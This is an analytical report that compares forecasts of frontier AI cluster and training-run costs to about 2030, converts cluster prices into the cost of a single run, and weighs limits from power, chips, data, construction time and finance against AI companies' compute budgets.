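Since 2024, company leaders, scenario writers and analysts have forecast clusters costing $100 billion, $200 billion and $1 trillion by about 2030. Most of these figures are the cost of acquiring the cluster. A six-month training run uses up roughly an eighth of that, so a $200 billion cluster implies a run costing closer to $30 billion. Forecasts of particular clusters are easier to check than lines fitted to past costs, because anyone can compare them with the power, chips and money available to build them.

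### From $1 billion models to a $1 trillion cluster

On a podcast in late 2024, Dario Amodei guessed that most leading developers were working at a scale of about $1 billion, give or take a factor of three. He expected that to rise to a few billion dollars in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026, according to DCD, a trade publication on data centres, and he expected developers to aim to build $100 billion clusters by 2027.

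Amodei's $1 billion figure was the cost of training "the models that exist now or are being trained now", while his $100 billion figure was the price of a cluster. Six months on a $100 billion cluster costs roughly $14 billion, so taken literally, his figures imply that the cost of a run rises about 14-fold in three years, not 100-fold.

The same ambiguity makes the forecast hard to score. Grok 4, the most expensive known run of 2025, cost about $490 million, well below the few billion Amodei forecast. But xAI's Colossus cluster had already cost at least $7 billion, so his 2025 figure was too low if it referred to cluster prices. The only public clue for 2026 comes from Duprey (2026), who reports in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. At $50,000 each, the price the *AI 2027* compute forecast assumed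 for that generation, the chips would cost at least $5 billion, and using them for six months would cost at least about $600 million. Neither minimum confirms the forecast of $10 billion.

Amodei has continued to use $10 billion as the figure for the next step in training costs. In a talk published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he said "now we're getting to" models that cost $10 billion to train. In February 2026 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the example of a company whose last model cost $1 billion and whose next would cost $10 billion, but he stressed that he had made up these round numbers.

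In *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended a similar sequence to $1 trillion. He assumed that the compute of the largest runs would keep growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. The largest training cluster would then cost tens of billions of dollars around 2026, hundreds of billions around 2028 and more than $1 trillion around 2030. The 2030 cluster would draw about 100 gigawatts (GW), more than a fifth of US electricity production. The $1 trillion is the cost of acquiring the cluster, and the forecast depends on companies raising as much money as the trend requires.

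*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, starts from the supply of chips. It projects that the world's stock will grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The leading AI company's share would rise from about 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent, and its yearly computing bill would rise from $6 billion in 2024 to $100 billion in 2027. The forecast's quarterly figures, however, add up to $120 billion for 2027.

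Only part of that bill is for training runs. Dean put their share at 30 percent in early 2027, falling to 20 percent by the end of the year as the company spent more on experiments and automated research. Multiplying each quarter's bill by the training share gives about $28 billion for the year. The scenario divides this among successive models, so each training period costs roughly $11 billion to $14 billion. Dean called the division of compute "a best guess not an informed forecast", and unlike the forecast of chip supply, it depends on the scenario's very fast progress in AI.

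### The $200 billion supercomputer

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, gathered data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, each on a single campus. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year in 2025 dollars, with a 90 percent interval of 1.8 to 2.1. Power grew 2.0-fold a year and computing speed 2.5-fold.

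The researchers then extended these trends from Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and a power requirement of 300 megawatts in March 2025:

$7 billion × 1.9^5.25 ≈ $200 billion in June 2030.

The machine would have 2 million chips and draw 9 GW. The $200 billion covers chips, servers and networks. Pilz and colleagues add about $90 billion for the data centre, at $10 billion per gigawatt.

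Using the low and high ends of the interval for the growth rate gives $150 billion and $340 billion. The choice of starting point changes the forecast more. Nine months before March 2025, the fastest machine in the data was a Meta cluster with $900 million of hardware, and the same growth from there would give only $42 billion in June 2030. The dataset covers just 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so a single missing machine could change the forecast substantially. Still, Colossus looks like a fair starting point, because 1.9-fold annual growth from Summit, the $200 million US government machine that led in 2019, gives about $8 billion by March 2025.

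Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year, more slowly than the 2.4-fold a year that Cottier and colleagues found for the cost of training runs. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to longer runs and rising pay for researchers. Pay cannot be a reason, because the 2.4-fold figure excludes it. Longer runs are enough to explain the difference. By their figures, run length grew 1.4-fold a year, which together with the growth in hardware costs would make the cost of training runs grow 2.7-fold a year (1.9 × 1.4).

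### Deutsche Bank's $900 billion

The largest recent figure is about $900 billion for hardware, which Deutsche Bank's research institute published on 13 October 2026. The bank assumed that training an AGI-level model would take 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times as much as Grok 4. Finishing the run in four months on Nvidia's current Vera Rubin chips would require 26 GW of power and 7.8 million chips, at $115,000 per chip. The most detailed account of the calculation is a Chinese-language article on the news portal Sina (新浪网), *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026).

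The $900 billion is therefore the price of a hypothetical cluster. The bank expected better and cheaper technology to cut the cost of the hardware, including power equipment, to about $200 billion by 2030, and estimated that a single run would cost about $20 billion. That ratio of ten to one is reasonable, because if the hardware lasts four years, a four-month run uses a twelfth of its life, or $17 billion of the $200 billion, which leaves $3 billion for electricity and other costs.

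The calculation also assumes that each chip can sustain 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the speed needed to finish the run in four months. Dean had expected the Rubin generation to peak at half that speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the bank probably assumed faster, less precise number formats. At the peak speed Dean expected and 40 percent utilisation, the run would need about 40 million chips.

Deutsche Bank did not predict that anyone would carry out such a run. It considered superintelligence by 2030 possible, but its ordinary case for investing in AI did not depend on it.

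### From the price of a cluster to the cost of a run

The amount of a cluster's price to charge to one run depends on how long the hardware stays useful:

cost of run = hardware price × run length ÷ hardware life + power × hours × electricity price.

If a company used the whole of Pilz and colleagues' projected 2030 machine for six months, and the hardware lasted four years, the run would use up an eighth of the $200 billion hardware cost, or $25 billion. Drawing 9 GW for 4,380 hours at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $3 billion, for a total of $28 billion. If the $90 billion data centre lasted 20 years, six months of its use would add another $2 billion.

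Spreading the cost evenly over four years gives a low estimate for the first run. The faster depreciation applied earlier to Epoch AI's scenarios would raise the hardware cost to between $30 billion and $40 billion.

The table applies the simple formula to each cluster forecast. Dean's figure needs no conversion because it is a yearly computing bill, which already spreads out the cost of the hardware. Amodei gave no figure for power, so his line assumes the same power per dollar as Pilz and colleagues.

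| Forecast | Stated figure | What it prices | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, for about 2030 | Over $1 trillion | Cluster drawing 100 GW | $160 billion (six months) |
| Amodei, for 2027 | $100 billion | Cluster | $14 billion (six months) |
| Dean, for 2027 | $100–120 billion | One company's yearly computing | $11–14 billion |
| Pilz and colleagues, for June 2030 | $200 billion | Hardware drawing 9 GW | $28 billion (six months) |
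| Deutsche Bank, 2026 chips | $900 billion | Hardware drawing 26 GW | $81 billion (four months) |
| Deutsche Bank, for 2030 | $200 billion | Computing and power hardware | $20 billion (bank's figure) |

Converting the figures to the cost of a training run removes much of the apparent disagreement. The $200 billion from Pilz and colleagues is four times Scharre's projection of $50 billion for the largest run of 2030, but the run it implies costs little more than half what Scharre projects. The $200 billion is also 33 to 50 times the $4 billion to $6 billion from Cotra's method, but the implied run costs only 5 to 7 times as much as Cotra's figures. The $900 billion is 5,000 to 9,000 times the medians of roughly $100 million to $180 million from the 2022 tournament. The bank's $20 billion, which is the comparable figure, is still 110 to 200 times those medians, and that part of the gap is a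 real disagreement about spending.

Two assumptions in the conversion could still be far wrong. One is that a single run uses the whole cluster. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers were about ten times as fast as the largest known runs required, and companies also used them for experiments and for serving customers. If that tenfold ratio persists, the largest run of 2030 would cost about $3 billion on a $200 billion cluster.

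The other is the price of capacity. In the February 2026 interview, Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that price, 9 GW for six months costs $45 billion to $68 billion. Part of the difference is that hardware has become more expensive per gigawatt. Pilz and colleagues' forecast implies $22 billion of hardware per gigawatt, while Deutsche Bank's calculation with 2026 chips implies about $35 billion.

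### Power

Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main obstacle. They thought a 2 GW machine would likely be feasible in 2028, but expected a 9 GW one by 2030 to face severe difficulties with permits and equipment, and perhaps local opposition. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and no known industrial site uses that much. In early 2025, nobody had publicly reported a data-centre campus above 1 GW.

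The strongest counterargument is that a single training run can be split across several sites. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several supercomputers, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. A company could spread 9 GW over five or six campuses, each of a size that companies can already build. Pilz and colleagues themselves concluded that power shortages would push companies to do this.

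Total supply has since grown quickly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and 370 GW by 2031. On that forecast, a 9 GW run would use a small part of the world's capacity in 2030. Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster would need more than a quarter of the 2031 total, and Deutsche Bank's 26 GW run would have needed nearly all the capacity that existed at the start of 2026.

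Dean expected AI to use 50 GW in the United States by the end of 2027, only about 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. The difficulty is connecting a large new user to the grid, rather than a lack of total capacity. Deutsche Bank still listed grid connections as a bottleneck in October 2026 and reported waits of up to three years for some transformers. By late 2026 power was less of a limit for companies that could train across many sites, but getting 9 GW in one place was still hard.

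### Chip production

A cluster of two million chips would probably need a modest share of the supply. Pilz and colleagues estimated that manufacturers would make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so the cluster would take between 1 and 27 percent of that year's production. The range is wide because estimates of recent production differed by more than a factor of two and assumed annual growth ranged from 1.3-fold to 2-fold. At the low end, a full year's production would be less than the 7.8 million chips in Deutsche Bank's calculation.

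The slowest stage of production limits how many chips can be made. In 2025 Dean identified advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory as the limits through 2027, and expected each to allow production to grow about 1.65-fold a year. Silicon wafers were plentiful, since AI chips used at most 3 percent of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, in 2023. But Dean expected wafers to become scarce after 2027 and slow growth to about 1.25-fold a year.

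The 2026 update predicts the same slowdown. *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031 projects that annual growth in the world's AI compute will fall from 3.4-fold in the past to 2.2-fold in 2026 and 1.25-fold by 2031. The main cause is a shortage of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. About 700 of these machines should exist by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could make enough chips for 390 to 430 GW of AI compute between 2026 and 2031, slightly more than the forecast requires.

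In February 2026, Amodei gave a much more optimistic rough estimate. He thought the industry was building 10 to 15 GW that year and that this would triple annually, to perhaps 300 GW in 2029 alone. His figures add up to well over 400 GW by the end of 2029, more than Europe 2031's forecast for two years later. If the lithography estimate is right, the tripling has to stop before then.

Chips had become scarcer by late 2026. According to the same forecast, the supply chain was already working close to its maximum capacity. The Deutsche Bank study found that the price of renting a graphics chip for a year had risen by about a third in twelve months, according to the journalist 张 in *生存还是毁灭？*, another Chinese report on the study. Older chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, so the rise suggests that demand was growing faster than supply.

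A shortage of chips limits compute more than it limits cost. If it raises chip prices by a third, a company with a fixed budget trains a smaller model, and a company that still trains the larger model pays more. A shortage could therefore make a forecast of FLOP too high even if the forecast of cost is correct.

### Training data

Larger runs need more data as well as more chips. At 40 percent utilisation, the machine that Pilz and colleagues project would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six months, about 250 times the compute used to train Grok 4. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, a model trained with that much compute would need about 650 trillion tokens, compared with the 13 trillion used for GPT-4. Deutsche Bank reports that developers may exhaust the supply of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

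Developers can get around this mainly by having existing models write new training text and by doing more reinforcement learning. Dean expected both to grow. He forecast that generating synthetic data would take 20 percent or more of the leading company's compute, and that later stages of training would rise from 40 percent of training compute in 2024 to 60 percent in 2026 and 95 percent by the end of 2027.

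These methods work best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Deutsche Bank considers the ability to verify AI output the new scarce resource. The data limit has eased since the 2022 tournament, but the compute used to generate training data counts as research compute, not as part of the final run. A company could therefore spend far more on a model while the cost of its largest run barely rose.

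### Communication delay

A training run consists of many steps, and the chips must combine their results after each step before starting the next. Adding chips lets the company process more data per step, but past a certain amount the extra data improves the model less and less. The run still needs a minimum number of steps, and each step takes at least as long as signals need to pass through the model and between the chips. Together, these limits cap the compute that one run can use effectively in a given time.

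In a 2024 study of whether growth could continue through 2030, Epoch AI put this maximum above 10³⁰ FLOP, higher than its limits for power and chips. The six-month run on Pilz and colleagues' machine would use about a tenth of that compute. Deutsche Bank's four-month run of 10³⁰ FLOP would come much closer to the maximum.

Spreading a run over several sites increases the delay, because a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. The links between sites also carry less data than those inside a building. Dean thought poor connections had already limited OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI rented chips from at least three companies, and Dean thought it unlikely that enough of the chips were linked well enough for a run larger than one using about 100,000 H100s for four months.

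Companies can reduce the effect of communication delay between distant sites by having the sites exchange results less often. Reinforcement learning also helps, because many copies of a model can attempt problems separately and send back only the outcomes. As this stage of training has grown, communication delay has probably become less of a constraint on how much a company can spend, though developers publish too little about their networks for outsiders to confirm it.

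### Run length

Longer runs also cost more. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the duration of the largest runs grew 1.4-fold a year. If this continued, the largest runs of 2030 would last 16 months. A run of that length on the $200 billion machine would cost about $75 billion, compared with $28 billion for six months and $14 billion for 90 days.

A 16-month training run is probably too long. Chips and algorithms improve during a run, so a company that starts later can overtake one that committed early. A long run also delays revenue from the finished model. Pilz and colleagues note that 16 months would exceed an earlier estimate of the best length, and that if runs stop getting longer, clusters will have to grow faster for training compute to keep rising four- to fivefold a year.

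However, developers can keep training a model after its first release. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company does this in 2027, adding 10²⁸ FLOP at a time to a model whose first training ended in March. Such a sequence has no natural maximum length. Counting it as one run rather than several would change the cost of the "largest run" more than most of the physical limits would.

### Construction time

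In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer to complete. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, since a mistake would be ruinous. They would rather expand in stages of perhaps tenfold and see what each stage earns before financing the next. If each stage takes longer to build than the last, investors must wait longer to see those earnings, and expansion slows.

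The estimated lead times run from the decision to build until the equipment is in use.

| Investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
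| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI inferred from this that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. It estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, or around 2035 if lead times lengthen.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so simply adding one year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. Epoch AI's delay is five years because it accumulates from one stage to the next. The rule is also uncertain. The essay's best guess is one year per tenfold increase, but it later refers to eight months and says it could be four months.

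There are good reasons to think companies can build faster. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, although projects of its size typically took one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have financing, and they can open a campus one building at a time. A government determined to win an AI race could pay for much of the work in advance. However, Meta does not expect to complete Hyperion, a cluster of more than 1.5 GW, until late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began.

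Epoch AI's argument concerns a company's total compute. The company's largest training run can grow faster than that total for a while if it gets a larger share, and Epoch AI thought this could sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute for another one or two years. Some companies had plenty of room to do this, since the largest supercomputers were ten times as fast as the largest runs needed.

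Total investment had not slowed by October 2026. Deutsche Bank put the combined capital spending of five large technology companies at nearly $800 billion for the year. But that money pays for both new projects and ones approved earlier, so a change in plans would show up late in the total. Construction lead times are a more useful check. A six-month run that ends in December 2030 needs its cluster by the middle of that year. With a lead time of two to three years, construction must begin between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A chip factory that takes four to five years to build would have had to start by mid-2026, so factories started later will probably contribute little to the runs of 2030.

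### Finance

AI companies must order computing before they know what they will earn, a danger Amodei explained in the February 2026 interview. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Because data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, Anthropic had to decide early how much of that growth to count on.

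Amodei gave the example of a company that orders $1 trillion of computing a year, starting at the end of 2027. Over five years it would owe $5 trillion. If its revenue came to only $800 billion a year, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy, a remark that Fortune (2026) also reported. That could happen if the company misjudged its revenue growth by just one year. He concluded that a company therefore commits hundreds of billions of dollars rather than trillions, even if it expects extremely capable AI within a few years.

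Amodei also thought a company would spend less on training than it could finance, because training has diminishing returns. In his example, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing, half of it on training. Moving another $20 billion into training would make the model only about 1.4 times larger, and the money might earn more if spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. This supports the objection that Cotra's budget method gives a ceiling rather than a forecast.

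So far revenue has supported the optimists. Anthropic's revenue reached about $65 billion a year by September 2026, slightly ahead of the tenfold path that Amodei had considered too risky to rely on. A year earlier, the consultancy Bain had forecast that revenue would fall $800 billion short of what was needed to fund the demand for AI computing (Fortune, 2025), and Deutsche Bank had warned that technology spending could not "remain parabolic". In October 2026 Deutsche Bank estimated the AI industry's revenue outside China at more than $200 billion for the year, up from under $1 billion in 2022, and expected the five companies' capital spending to pass $1 trillion a year around 2030.

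According to the bank, the large cloud companies' capital spending was growing faster than the cash from their operations, and they were borrowing more to cover the difference. Plans for 2030 therefore depend more on interest rates and lenders' confidence than those of 2024, when the companies could pay for most of their data centres themselves.

A $200 billion cluster still looks possible to finance. Including its buildings, it would cost $290 billion, or about $115 billion a year over two and a half years of construction, which is roughly a seventh of what the five companies were spending in 2026. The developer does not have to own the cluster, and the owner can rent it to other customers after the training run. A trillion-dollar cluster built over three years would take more than two fifths of their 2026 spending every year, and its owner would need customers for 100 GW of capacity after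 the run.

Financing the whole industry's growth is harder. At Amodei's prices, the 300 GW he tentatively projected for 2029 would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, or more than a tenth of US GDP. Amodei did not expect compute to keep tripling. He thought AI might raise economic growth to 10 or 20 percent a year, which is far too slow to fund continued tripling. He also thought developers would eventually spend about as much on each new model as on the last.

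## What AI companies spend on compute and how much goes to the largest run

Anthropic's accounts and testimony from OpenAI now show roughly what each company pays for computing per year. Neither company publishes the cost of its largest training run, but that run has to fit within its computing budget, so a forecaster can start from that budget and estimate the share spent on the run.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

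Anthropic's figures are the more detailed because it filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. It spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, a short item on TMTPost, a Chinese business site. That was 58 percent of revenue, up from 48 percent in the second quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts revenue at $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third, so spending on computing and infrastructure grew by nearly 80 percent from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter.

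Higher prices account for some of the growth in Anthropic's spending, so the amount of computing it bought grew more slowly. About $5 billion of its third-quarter bill was for short-term commitments, which it told investors cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, converts the company's third-quarter figure to a yearly rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), so a fourth quarter like the third would bring the year's total to about $29 billion, below the $40 billion rate.

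OpenAI has the larger budget. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony from its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure is consistent with the data centre capacity OpenAI has disclosed, which rose from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW during the year. Dividing $16 billion by the average capacity, 1.25 GW, gives $12.8 billion per gigawatt, near the middle of the $10 billion to $15 billion a year that Amodei quoted.

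Both companies pay cloud providers to rent most of their chips. Google and Meta own most of theirs, and their accounts do not separate spending on AI laboratories from spending on cloud services and advertising. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, while OpenAI had about 1.7 million, so outsiders can't tell whether Google has more computing power for its models than OpenAI.

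These budgets often appear beside two larger kinds of figure, long-term spending commitments and cloud companies' capital spending. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, but will pay it over several years. Large cloud companies' capital spending is also a poor measure of current computing because, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out, part of it goes towards data-centre leases and power contracts for future capacity.

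### Why a budget is not a run

Most research compute goes on experiments, synthetic data and models that companies never release, rather than on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

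| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The last column covers every model released in a matching period, so the largest run cost less than the amount shown. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu calculated the chip-hours each model needed from its training compute and priced them at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They matched spending to models released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development before releasing it.

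MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, close to the other two companies' shares. That figure is somewhat too low because it excludes Hailuo's final training runs but still counts Hailuo's research in the total. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed bill leaves out research run on its own hardware.

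The Chinese figures make it less likely that OpenAI's 10 percent was unique to one company or one year. They are weaker evidence about a company with $25 billion of research compute, which is more than a hundred times what either Chinese company spent. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share of their compute into final runs, since they can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not.

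These are shares of spending. Final runs use chips more fully than experiments do, so they probably account for more than 10 percent of a company's total FLOP. A forecast that starts from total FLOP instead of the budget would need a higher share.

AI agents that carry out research are a newer use of research compute. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12 percent of its research compute and safety work about 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At OpenAI, the value of researchers' coding agent use, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If agents take up more of the budget, the share going to final training runs could fall below its 2024 level even as those runs become more expensive.

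### The turn away from larger pretraining in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, in February 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed that summer with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern.

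At the start of 2025, OpenAI did not have enough chips for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP alongside its other work. You's estimates were that it had around 500,000 chips and that the run would have occupied about half of them for three months. By one estimate, serving users took another 44 percent. That would have left about 6 percent for all experiments and other models.

It could also improve its models through reinforcement learning on problems that require reasoning, which gave gains comparable to those from a larger pretraining run at a small fraction of the cost. Better algorithms helped too. Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result".

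Both reasons for the change were likely to weaken. Companies were adding chips quickly, and the later stages of training had grown so much that they were beginning to cost about as much as pretraining. Researchers at Epoch AI doubted that those stages could keep growing at the same pace for much more than a year. Josh You expected the next pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027.

A training run with twice Grok 4's compute would not necessarily set a record for cost. It would cost about $1 billion at Grok 4's cost per FLOP, but only about $440 million by mid-2027 if price-performance improved by a factor of 1.49 a year. The lower figure is slightly less than the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

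The size of the largest training run so far is also uncertain. Some observers thought xAI had already reached 10²⁷ FLOP with Grok 4, while others put it closer to 10²⁶. Epoch AI's figure is 5 × 10²⁶. At the same cost per FLOP, the run would have cost about $1 billion at the highest of these figures and $100 million at the lowest.

### Whether a later run cost more

No run since Grok 4 has a credible public estimate above $490 million. The nearest candidate is GPT-6 Astra. Using its reported chips for six months would cost at least $600 million, but OpenAI has not published the length of the run, and two months would cost a third as much.

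A gap in a public database could reflect either a pause or a lack of disclosure. For 2025 there is good evidence of a pause in pretraining, because Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's compute and the chip shortage explains why OpenAI held back. For 2026, secrecy is the more likely explanation. If 60 percent of OpenAI's $50 billion in compute spending goes to research, a run the size of Grok 4 would use 1.6 percent of its research compute. In 2024, all its final runs together used about 10 percent. If no run has passed Grok 4, OpenAI would have had to divide its training among many models of similar size or sharply cut the share of compute it uses for final runs.

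AI companies have information that outsiders lack. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a review in which Anthropic showed internal data to staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the review included training compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why Anthropic's models were improving more quickly. That counts against a sudden jump in the size of Anthropic's runs, but it is consistent with steady growth well past the size of Grok 4's.

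### From a budget to the largest run

The top-down estimate multiplies a company's budget by three shares:

cost of largest run = total compute spending × research share × final-run share × largest run's share of final runs.

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving users, which makes the research share 60 percent. Downing reports that less than a third of the bill went to serving customers in the first half of 2026, so the research share may have risen since. The final-run share was about 10 percent at OpenAI in 2024. There is very little evidence for the last share, though Denain and Wu attribute about 40 percent of MiniMax's 2025 training compute to Hailuo 02.

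The table applies three sets of assumed shares to a company that spends $40 billion a year. The first two shares in the high case come from Dean, who projected that a leading company in 2027 would use about 20 percent of its compute for training runs and another 20 percent for customers.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research share | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Final-run share | 5% | 10% | 25% |
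| Largest run's share | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Part of the whole budget | 0.75% | 3% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest run | $300 million | $1.2 billion | $6.4 billion |

The high result is 21 times the low one, and the final-run share contributes more to that range than either of the other two inputs. If a company disclosed this share, the high result would be about four times the low one.

Because spending is growing so fast, the estimate also depends on which period's spending is used. A model released at the end of 2026 would have used some computing from the second quarter, when Anthropic was paying at a rate of about $22 billion a year. Applying the central shares to that rate gives an estimate of $670 million instead of $1.2 billion.

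Applying the central shares to OpenAI's $16 billion in 2025 gives $480 million, almost exactly the estimated cost of Grok 4. The match is weak evidence for the shares, because xAI trained Grok 4, not OpenAI. xAI had less than half of OpenAI's computing at the end of that year, so it must have put a larger share of a smaller budget into one run. The most expensive run in a year can therefore come from a company without the largest budget, and a forecaster who applies average shares to the biggest spender would miss it.

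### Why spending growth must slow before 2030

If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, four more years would bring it to

$40 billion × 4⁴ ≈ $10 trillion a year.

That would be roughly a tenth of the world's economic output, or a third of US GDP, spent on one company's computing. If OpenAI's compute spending tripled each year from $50 billion, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2030. Neither figure is believable without an economic transformation, so growth has to slow before 2030.

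For a while, the two companies can increase their compute faster than the supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start at 20 percent, quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, and reach about 80 percent within five years. New supply may be growing more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the world's total grew at that rate, the two companies would need all of it after about three and a half years.

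Once they had used up this headroom, they could quadruple their compute only if the whole industry did. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year, even as chips became better value. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI judges that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

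Anthropic's contracts point to much slower growth than fourfold. If the company paid its $895 billion of commitments in equal annual amounts, it would spend about $90 billion a year over ten years, or about $180 billion a year over five. Both periods are assumptions, and Anthropic can sign more contracts before 2030. But even $180 billion a year corresponds to growth of less than 1.5 times a year from the current rate.

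The next table combines several growth rates with the central assumption that the largest run takes 3 percent of a company's compute spending.

| Growth per year from late 2026 | Yearly compute spending in late 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $200 billion | $6 billion |
| 2 times | $640 billion | $19 billion |
| 3 times | $3.2 trillion | $97 billion |
| 4 times | $10 trillion | $310 billion |

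With growth of 2 times a year, the $19 billion estimate would become about $5 billion with the low share or $100 billion with the high share. So uncertainty about how a company divides its budget affects the estimate about as much as the difference between growth of 1.5 and 3 times a year.

### Whether cheaper training reduces spending

Several teams in the 2022 tournament expected better algorithms and cheaper chips to hold down the cost of a run. The opposite view is often called the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. Axios applies it to AI, where the cost of computing is falling but usage is rising faster, so total spending grows.

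When the price of computing falls, spending on it rises only if buyers increase their purchases by a larger factor than the price fell. This happened between GPT-4 and Grok 4, when training compute grew far more than the amount of computing a dollar buys. Lower prices did not necessarily cause the extra spending, since revenue, competition and investors' enthusiasm also grew. In 2026, the companies' budgets grew severalfold even though chip rental prices rose. Demand for better models seems to explain more of the growth in spending than cheaper computing does.

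Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason why more productive researchers would lead a company to buy more computing. Researchers produce ideas and computing tests them, so each is worth more when the other is plentiful. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI tools double effective labour while compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46. An extra unit of compute also becomes 1.46 times as valuable, which gives a company a reason to buy more. If it doubles its research compute too, progress is twice as fast.

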